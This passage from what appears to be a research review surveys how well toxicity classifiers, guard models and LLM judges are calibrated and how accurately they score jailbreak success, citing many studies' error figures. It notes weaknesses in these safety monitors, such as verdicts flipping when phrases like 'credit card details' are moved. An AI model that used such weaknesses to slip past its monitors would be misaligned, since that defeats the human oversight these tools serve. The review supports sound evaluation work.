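Many of these papers used a cut-off score to classify text as toxic or not. *RealToxicityPrompts* used 0.5. Others used 0.7, often without reporting it, and Vidgen and colleagues cite 0.8 as Perspective's recommendation. The choice of cut-off can change the findings. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the election data, received about 3,700 tweets, of which ten scored above 0.7 and two above 0.8. Using the higher cut-off makes the measured abuse five times rarer and changes when it seems to have happened.

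Using the same cut-off also didn't guarantee comparable results over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with a later version of the API. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The rescoring also changed the order of models on HELM, a large language-model benchmark. A newer model could therefore seem less toxic than an older one only because its outputs were scored later.

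Another problem is that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation omitted. This matters more for chatbots than for comment sections, because a long answer that becomes abusive in its third paragraph could get a low score no matter how well calibrated the classifier was.

Perspective also often ranked text badly when used outside its original purpose. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no cut-off gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human labels for political incivility. Recalibration can't fix this because it changes the scores without changing how the tweets rank. Performance also varied by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

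Some researchers wanted the score to measure severity, which is a different quantity. Under Jigsaw's reading, a mild insult that everyone recognises as rude should score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of immigration posts on X, gives this difference as its main reason for using a language model instead of Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own tests for bias, so outsiders could find Perspective's faults more easily than those of closed commercial tools. In tests on real-world data, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models.

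### Estimating a toxicity rate from the scores

A badly calibrated classifier can still help estimate how much text is toxic if people label a sample. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, did this for comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They started from 15,564 stories published in 2022 that had at least ten comments on each platform, and took equal numbers of comments per story so that a controversial story couldn't count for more on one platform than another.

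Wu and Resnick's human labels came from an earlier month, August 2021. They selected about 1,150 comments from each platform, oversampling the score ranges where labels would be most informative. Five US crowdworkers judged each comment using Jigsaw's definition, and the majority vote became the label. Wu and Resnick then fitted a smooth curve for each platform that maps Perspective scores to the probability of a toxic label.

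All the calibration curves lay below the diagonal, so Perspective overstated the probability of toxicity at every score. The size of the error varied by platform, and a YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. Averaging the raw scores gave estimates of the share of toxic comments that were far too high on all three platforms. With calibration, the estimates for 2022 were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

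These figures rely on labels from one month to interpret scores from later months, so some part of the relation between scores and labels has to stay the same. Wu and Resnick compare two assumptions about which part does. Under a *stable calibration curve*, a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic in the new data as in the old. Under *stable class-conditional densities*, toxic and harmless comments each keep the same distribution of scores, and only the proportion of toxic to harmless comments changes.

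A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 of a month's 1,000 comments are toxic. The classifier gives high scores to 60 of the toxic comments and 90 of the harmless ones, or 15% of all comments, and low scores to the rest. Then 40% of the high-scoring comments are toxic, compared with 4.7% of the low-scoring ones. The next month, 25% of comments score high.

- With a stable calibration curve, the new prevalence is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.047, or 13.5%.
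- With stable class-conditional densities, 60% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones still score high, so the prevalence has to satisfy $0.6\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.25$, which gives 30%.

The stable curve reduces the estimated change because it applies the same 60% false-alarm rate to the additional high scores as to the old ones. Each extra percentage point of high scores raises the estimate by 0.40 − 0.047, or about 0.35 points. This multiplier is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. The estimate must also stay between 4.7% and 40%, however the comments change.

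Assuming stable densities exaggerates the change because it fixes the rate of false alarms among harmless comments at 10%, so any rise in high scores has to be attributed to a larger share of toxic comments. If 60% of toxic comments score high, each extra percentage point of high scores raises the estimated prevalence by 1/(0.6 − 0.1), or 2 points. This increase can never be less than 1 point. If the share of high scores fell to 10%, the estimated prevalence would be zero.

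The two methods would agree if the classifier were perfect. Wu and Resnick tested how much a better classifier helps by simulating data where they knew the truth. They calibrated on a base dataset, then estimated the prevalence in a target dataset that kept one of the two properties fixed:

| What stayed fixed | Classifier | Base prevalence | True target prevalence | Estimate, stable curve | Estimate, stable densities |
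|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Densities | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

With a weak classifier, estimates based on the wrong assumption missed almost all of a tripling in the toxicity rate in one case, and in the other showed nearly everything as toxic when the rate had risen by only two points. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption shifted the estimates by only a few points. Discrimination, the ability to separate toxic from non-toxic content, therefore matters for estimating a rate even after calibration, because it limits the error if the calibration no longer holds.

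On the real data, the choice of assumption created much more uncertainty than sample size did. It even changed the order of the platforms: towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit if the densities were assumed to be stable, but more toxic if the curve was.

Wu and Resnick think a stable curve is the more plausible assumption for toxicity because the words come first and readers then judge them, so the same words should get the same verdict next month. The densities should be stable when the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a customer who dislikes a product writes a bad review. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable curve for toxicity. Two very different kinds of comment can both score 0.6, one almost always toxic and the other almost never, and the curve will move if the second kind becomes more common.

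In May 2022, Perspective suddenly began to return much lower scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick used the same labelled comments from 2021 to fit new curves for the new version. The stable-curve estimates then barely changed across the switch, while the other method's toxicity estimates fell sharply on all three platforms. Toxicity itself is unlikely to have dropped that very week, so the result favours the stable curve. It isn't decisive, because a method that mutes changes will tend to give smooth estimates whether or not its assumption is right.

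This also limits the earlier prevalence formula, which relies on stable densities. If Wu and Resnick are right about toxicity, the formula explains why Perspective's scores were too high but shouldn't be used to correct them for a new corpus. They advise always collecting some human labels when estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data. For a single estimate on one dataset, they consider the classifier of limited use, mainly for choosing which items people should label.

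The problem also arises with language models. A calibration curve fitted to one model's outputs may not hold for another's, particularly if the second model's developer trained it to avoid obvious insults.

### Do other classifiers do better?

A toxicity classifier can be well calibrated on average when tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on Civil Comments, a Jigsaw dataset of news-site comments, about 8% of them toxic. On held-out comments from the same source, the model's expected calibration error was only 0.013.

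Calibration error was larger than average for comments that mentioned one of eight identity groups, ranging from 0.039 to 0.144, against 0.010 for comments that mentioned none. Some of that difference comes from sample size, since small samples inflate this measure and the highest figure is based on only 83 comments sorted into 15 bins. Surana's confidence intervals also suggest inflation, because most of each interval lies above the estimate, as happens when resampling adds more noise. The verdicts still point to a real problem, since at a cut-off of 0.5 the error rate for comments mentioning white people was about 20 percentage points higher than for comments without identity terms.

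In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a Portuguese hate speech classifier's scores differed from the observed frequency of hate speech by 0.05 for scores under 0.1, but by 0.15 to 0.23 for scores from 0.1 to 0.4. Scores in the higher range matter when someone adds up thousands of them to estimate a rate.

Newer systems vary widely in how accurate their probabilities are. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read a question in plain language and return a probability instead of text. On 3,689 Bluesky posts, of which 30% were unsafe, Jev had a Brier score of 0.112 and Laya 0.313 when asked directly for a probability (lower is better). Laya did worse than if it had answered 0.30 for every post, which would have scored 0.21. Both models returned probabilities in the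 same format, so the format doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate.

General language models can also state a probability that their score is right, but this verbalised confidence can be badly calibrated. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) asked eight models to score texts on 14 qualities, including hate speech, and to state the probability that each score was close to the human one. Averaged over the 14 qualities, the calibration error of these probabilities ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the models. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated best with people's, but its calibration error was 0.47, which was not the lowest of the eight.

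For hate speech alone, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the GLM and DeepSeek models' confidence distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones well, with AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.904. MiniMax's AUROC was 0.778, and it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. If people reviewed only MiniMax's low-confidence verdicts, they would miss most of its errors.

### After Perspective

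Jigsaw is not helping users migrate from Perspective, and no single tool has replaced it in model evaluation. Developers and researchers now use open toxicity classifiers, commercial moderation services, guard models and general language models with a rubric. Scores from these tools are not interchangeable with Perspective's.

The closest substitute for Perspective is Detoxify, a family of open classifiers trained on data that Jigsaw released. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Detoxify's and Perspective's scores on tweets, and 0.72 between Perspective's and those of OpenAI's moderation service. Correlated scores tend to rise and fall together, but 0.7 may not mean the same on both tools, so a cut-off chosen for one can't be reused on the other without new labels.

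The same tool can be much less accurate on one dataset than on another, even at the same cut-off. Mazzoni and Failla ran five versions of Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.5. Accuracy was 79.5% to 81.0% on one set of offensive tweets, but 57.6% to 59.5% on another collection of social media posts.

OpenAI's service is free, as Perspective was, and its scores can also change without notice because users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model. Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard avoid this problem if researchers record which version they used, but their results also depend on how the policy is worded. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. They also want anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and prompts.

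*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* compared two small language models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemma3-4B, as toxicity scorers. GPT-4.1-nano performed better, but the study used Gemma3-4B because OpenAI's service was nearly ten times more expensive.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the service closes, researchers can still match these scores with existing human labels and fit calibration curves. But they won't be able to score a new model's outputs, so a toxicity rate published in 2027 will have no direct Perspective equivalent.

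## How confident are guard models, and how often are they right?

A guard model's score comes from the probabilities it gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe", so there is more reason to treat it as a probability than there is for a Perspective score. Still, most of the guard models that researchers have tested are badly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. They give almost every verdict a probability close to 1 and are wrong far more often than those probabilities imply.

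### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024: three versions of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard (one "defensive", one "permissive"), WildGuard, MD-Judge, and two HarmBench classifiers, one built on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. All nine can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts. The tests covered seven datasets of prompts, four of responses, and one of jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues left out commercial services such as Perspective because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

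WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4% (0.144 as a fraction), and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor. The middle column below leaves out two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, which contain only harmful items:

| Guard | ECE, prompts | ECE, prompts, without the all-harmful sets | ECE, responses |
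|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 17.8% |
| HarmBench (Llama 2) | – | – | 28.0% |

WildGuard ranks first on prompts because of those two datasets, where a tendency to predict "unsafe" lowers ECE. Its ECE on them was 4.4% and 6.3%, compared with 32.6% and 68.1% for the original Llama Guard. Without them, Aegis-Guard Permissive ranks first, and all six guards are within about five percentage points of each other.

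On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in six of the nine models, all except MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards. Though not overconfident, Aegis-Guard Defensive was still poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 20% on both tasks.

The same guard's calibration also varied a lot between datasets. The Llama 2 version of the HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 15.1% on responses from HarmBench and 52.5% on responses from WildGuardMix, a dataset of more varied conversations. Because this classifier is overconfident, it was probably wrong about roughly half of the WildGuardMix responses. It was trained to judge whether a response matches a described behaviour, which is a different task from deciding whether any given chat response is harmful.

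### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak dataset has 602 items, each with an adversarial prompt and the response it got. The six guards had ECEs from 34.9% to 69.3% on the prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts look less like the guards' training data than the responses do. The lower range is the relevant one for attack success rates, because they depend on the response.

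WildGuard combined the lowest ECE on jailbreak prompts, 34.9%, with an F1 score of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt its predictions in real use, but the two figures together point to a different problem from overconfidence. F1 is computed from true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

An F1 of 92.8% means about 0.155 errors for every true positive, so at most 13.4% of the verdicts could be wrong, even if the set had no true negatives. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, because confidence in any bin can exceed accuracy by at most that bin's error rate. So at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from *under*confidence, with WildGuard right more often than its scores suggest. That would be a problem for someone who uses the scores to set a cut-off, but not for someone who only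 counts verdicts. This reasoning holds only if both figures use the same labels; otherwise they can't be compared.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open chat model. These subsets have only 69 and 45 responses, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points. Chance could easily explain the order of the five models for which Llama Guard's ECE was between 23% and 28%.

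Llama Guard had its lowest ECE where it also had its lowest F1, 44.4%. Llama 2 probably refused most of the attacks, so there were few harmful responses to find. A guard can then have a low ECE because it is right about nearly all the refusals, even if it does badly on the few harmful responses.

Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards generalise poorly because their training responses came from a single source (Mistral for Aegis-Guard, Meta's internal Llama models for Llama Guard). WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a wider mix of models, and their average ECE over the ten response models is lower, at 18.6% to 20.1%, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% for the Llama Guard and Aegis models. But their calibration wasn't clearly more consistent across response models. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%, a wider spread than either Aegis guard had. The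 HarmBench classifiers also had an advantage because the jailbreak set comes from the project that trained them.

### General models and guards on the same items

Many evaluations use a general chat model as the judge instead of a guard model. Hu compared the two kinds in Safety-Flag, a benchmark released in July 2026. It contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, and about half of the items are harmful. Six general models answered A to flag an item or B not to flag it, and Hu calculated their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

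On average, the six models were 94% confident and 74% accurate. They differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | All verdicts wrong | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
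| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision.

The table mostly explains why OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but misses the most harm. For Gemma and both Qwen models, ECE is almost the same as the error rate. This happens when a model's confidence is always close to 100%, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is then just the share of wrong verdicts. OLMo is wrong almost twice as often as Gemma, but its average confidence is only about 80%, so the gap is smaller.

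OLMo's calibration errors also partly cancel out. On harmful items, its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an ECE of 31.0%. On harmless items, its confidence was apparently lower than its accuracy, with an ECE of 6.3%. Its overall ECE was 12.7%. If OLMo had been overconfident on both halves, the overall ECE would be close to the average of the two, 18.7%. Instead, it is close to half the difference between them, 12.4%, as expected if underconfidence on harmless items offset some of the overconfidence on harmful ones.

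Some of OLMo's remaining advantage comes from pooling the datasets. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses, and its ECE there was 44.6%. When Hu computed ECE separately for each dataset and averaged the results, OLMo's rose to 17.2%, about the same as Gemma's 17.1%. Part of that rise may come from the smaller samples, which inflate ECE.

OLMo's tendency to pass harmful items also depends on which letter stands for which answer. On a dataset of moral judgements, with A meaning "flag" and B meaning "don't flag", it missed 80% of the harmful items and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. When Hu swapped the letters, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. Much of the apparent leniency was therefore a bias toward answering B. Swapping the letters also reversed Gemma's main type of error on two of the three datasets that Hu checked, whereas rewording the instructions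 reversed it in only one of twelve tests. When a general model is used as a judge, its error rate is thus specific to the prompt as well as the model.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. The stated scores were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, and OLMo's ECE fell to 4.0%. However, the stated scores were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Stated confidence is the only option for some newer models, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which don't expose their token probabilities. Hu could therefore report only that gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

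Four guard models judged the same items, apart from the moral judgements, which guards aren't meant to handle:

| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Aegis-Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |

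The guards were better calibrated on average than the general models, and all of them raised fewer false alarms. Part of the calibration difference is due to Llama-3.1-8B, without which the general models' average ECE would be about 17%. WildGuard and Aegis-Guard were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the test datasets, but excluding those results raises the guards' average ECE only slightly, to 13%.

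Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harm than the average general model. Google's ShieldGemma has a policy that covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items it was never designed to catch. Those misses would still lower the measured attack success rate if a researcher used ShieldGemma to judge a wider range of harms.

### Guards released since 2025

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compares thirteen guards, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard from 2025, and introduces LLaDA-Guard. The averages below cover seven datasets, one of which contains only harmless prompts. The next column leaves that dataset out, since a guard that rarely flags anything does well on it. NLL is the measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

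| Guard | ECE | ECE without the all-harmless set | NLL | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0.47 | 78.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 8.8% | 0.48 | 84.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 8.9% | 0.35 | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 13.7% | 1.69 | 75.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 12.2% | 0.48 | 82.8% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on every measure. Its ECE was only about three points higher, but its NLL was more than three times as high, so it must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence. Qwen3Guard, run in its strict mode, was the best guard in the comparison at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

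LLaDA-Guard had the best average on ECE, NLL and F1 in a comparison run by its own developers. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it's unsafe. Its verdict is the label that makes the real words easier to recover. The other models predict a verdict word instead.

ECE values from different studies are hard to compare. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8% for WildGuard, while *Safety Reconstructed* reported 7.7% and 8.0%. Neither study explains the gap, which may come from different prompt templates or data preparation. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 in the same tests, and that comparison is more informative than either model's ECE alone.

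Llama Guard 3 was poorly calibrated on BeaverTails in both studies, with ECEs of 32.3% and 26.6%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method meant to make guards less sensitive to wording. After this training, Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of 22.9% on BeaverTails. IBM's Granite Guardian models were relatively well calibrated before the training.

Two recent papers try other ways to improve confidence estimates. *CorrectGuard* uses a separate model to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. On thirteen datasets that this model hadn't trained on, the best pairing still had an average ECE of 20.6%, although the predictions ranked right verdicts above wrong ones well. *ProbGuard* trains a guard for calibration, but the training target is an estimate, based on a response's opening words, of how risky the response will become. Its ECE therefore can't be compared with figures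 based on human labels of finished responses.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Part of the problem is that guards lean towards a verdict before they have read anything meaningful. Liu and colleagues gave six guards a prompt that contained only a space, then one that contained only the word "unsafe", and recorded the probability of a "safe" verdict:

| Guard | Only a space | Only the word "unsafe" |
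|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |

A blank prompt is harmless, so a confident "safe" is a reasonable answer. It's harder to justify Aegis-Guard Defensive classifying it as unsafe, or a single word with no context shifting Llama Guard's output by 57 points. WildGuard and Llama Guard 2, however, stayed confident that the word was safe. Attackers don't send blank prompts, so these results are only indirect evidence about errors on real text.

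*Safety Reconstructed* found similar jumps with realistic prompts. It showed the guards each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the score at every step. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low score to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" within the request could reverse a guard's verdict.

The paper attributes this to training that rewards only the verdict word, so a guard can succeed by spotting a few telling phrases and ignoring the rest. It tested this explanation by using LLaDA-Guard's trained weights in two ways. Average F1 was 86.0% when the model scored the whole text and 79.2% when it predicted the verdict word directly. Because F1 measures detection rather than calibration, the result is better evidence that this training causes wrong verdicts than that it causes overconfidence.

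Another cause, which matters more for attack success rates, is that guards meant to judge the response are often influenced by the prompt. Liu and colleagues paired a blank response with 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. A blank response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after the safe prompts and 16.4% after the unsafe ones. The two older versions of Llama Guard behaved similarly.

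*Safety Reconstructed* repeated the test with real text, attaching each of 250 safe responses once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of these responses that the guards flagged rose by:

- 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard
- 30.8 for WildGuard
- 20.8 for Llama Guard 3
- 14.0 for Granite Guardian
- 13.2 for Llama Guard 4
- 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard
- less than half a point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma

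NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which seems to avoid the problem almost entirely. In a jailbreak test, nearly every prompt is harmful, so a guard like Qwen3Guard or WildGuard would probably count some harmless responses as successful attacks. A false positive rate measured on ordinary conversations would understate how often this happens.

Reinforcement learning can also make a guard overconfident. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3, a general chat model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. One version learned to predict the correct label directly. The other wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if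 it was wrong. On the rest of the dataset, they performed as follows:

| Model | Wrong, trained on labels | ECE, trained on labels | Wrong, reinforcement learning | ECE, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3% | 3.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.9% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate, but their ECE is nearly equal to their error rate, which is a sign of near-total certainty, as in Gemma's results. The models were already overconfident before this training, with ECEs from 16.2% to 24.3%, and the training did not correct that. The reward is the same whether the model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. The model's reasoning also settles the answer before it writes the verdict, so the verdict only repeats that answer.

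Training on labels uses the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities, but only on data like the training set. On XSTest, which the models hadn't trained on, the ECE of the label-trained versions rose to between 6.8% and 11.9%. The guards in Liu and colleagues' study were also trained on labelled examples and tested on unfamiliar prompts that other people had labelled.

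A released guard that reasons before answering shows the same near-certainty. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which judges text and images, were at zero or one. Generating the reasoning again changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3% and a slightly higher F1 on responses. The two guards differ in more than the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Such extreme scores leave almost no room to adjust the cut-off. When Na required a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

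## How accurate are the judges that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded?

An attack success rate is only as accurate as the verdicts it is calculated from, and a judge's accuracy varies greatly with the responses it judges. For example, the HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 93% of responses in one test and 45% in another.

### Validation in 2024

*HarmBench* (2024), the benchmark that introduced the classifier, tested it on about 600 human-labelled responses from all the benchmark's models and attacks. The sample included both responses the classifier flagged and responses it passed. The classifier agreed with the human label 93.2% of the time. GPT-4 with a judging prompt agreed 88.4% of the time, a search for refusal phrases 69.9%, and an early version of Llama Guard 66.9%.

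The 93.2% figure is probably a little optimistic, because the developers also used these responses to build the classifier. They adjusted GPT-4's prompts until GPT-4 did well on the responses, then trained the classifier to copy GPT-4's verdicts, checking its accuracy on the same responses during the 15 rounds of training.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared judges' grades with those of five hired annotators on 1,361 responses. The annotators graded each response from 1 to 5, and their median grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, counted as the correct one. On average, the StrongREJECT rubric's grades were 0.012 too high, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts were 0.013 too high, and verdicts based on a search for refusal phrases were 0.484 too high.

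Most of these responses were easy to judge, though. OpenAI's moderation service had an average error of 0.761 on the responses that people graded above zero but only 0.197 on all responses, so at most 26% (0.197/0.761) of the responses can have been graded above zero. On those responses, the average error rose from 0.077 overall to 0.196 for the StrongREJECT rubric, and from 0.090 to 0.239 for the HarmBench classifier.

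### False alarms and misses

In June 2026, Gao retested the HarmBench classifier on 596 responses from its own validation set and gave the same responses to three small general models with a short rubric. The false positive rates below follow from Gao's other figures, which imply that 270 of the responses were harmful:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
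| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16.0% | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 12.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 57.1% |

The HarmBench classifier missed only 7 of the 270 harmful responses but flagged 52 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B made the opposite mistake, finding only 16 of the harmful responses. Its accuracy of 57.1% was barely better than the 54.7% a judge would get by calling every response harmless. The same set of responses would therefore yield very different attack success rates depending on the judge.

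Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a dedicated classifier to a general model, but the experiment is too narrow to support that as a general rule. Gao tested only small general models, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on a free GPU, and used a single untuned rubric.

Gao also calculated a harm probability for every response but reported no AUROC or reliability diagram, so it's unclear why the general models missed so many harmful responses. They may have ranked the responses well but needed a cut-off below 0.5, or they may have been unable to tell harmful responses from harmless ones.

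Qwen2.5-7B, which had an F1 score of 0.29 in Gao's test, did much better in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026). Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general models with five judging prompts on eight tasks, mostly involving harmful content. They dropped small models with an average F1 below 0.85, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only model of up to 8 billion parameters to pass. They asked for an explanation as well as a verdict, while Gao took the first word of the answer. The tasks also differed, and Biskupski and Kleber's jailbreak set had only 34 items, all labelled by one person, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

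Mu ran the prompts of five published judges on a larger general model, with 27 billion parameters, and compared the results with those of the HarmBench classifier on two human-labelled sets. One of the five, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On the first set, which contains 400 responses, including refusals, JADES was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. A general model can therefore match or beat the dedicated classifier if it is large enough and has a good prompt.

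The prompt made a big difference even with the same model. Mu's second set contains 330 responses, none of them refusals and 73 of them successful jailbreaks. JADES judged 95.2% of the 330 correctly and flagged 3.9% of the harmless ones. The prompt from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, asks for a single overall verdict. It was right on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks. Mu notes that the JADES developers created the first set and the developers of another judge created the second, so each set could favour its creators' own method.

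### Accuracy near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 100 HarmBench requests using five types of attack. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or above counted as harmful. Four automated judges then assessed the same responses: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge, a model trained to judge jailbreaks.

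The main comparison used 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made its verdicts reliable. Even on the 41 requests that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was 70%.

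These figures cover only responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. The researchers filtered the responses this way because some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, too many for people to label. People judged 1,437 of the remaining responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), though the paper's text swaps the two percentages. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly scored every harmless response in the set as harmful.

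A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses:

- 9,800 are refusals or other text that any judge would pass.
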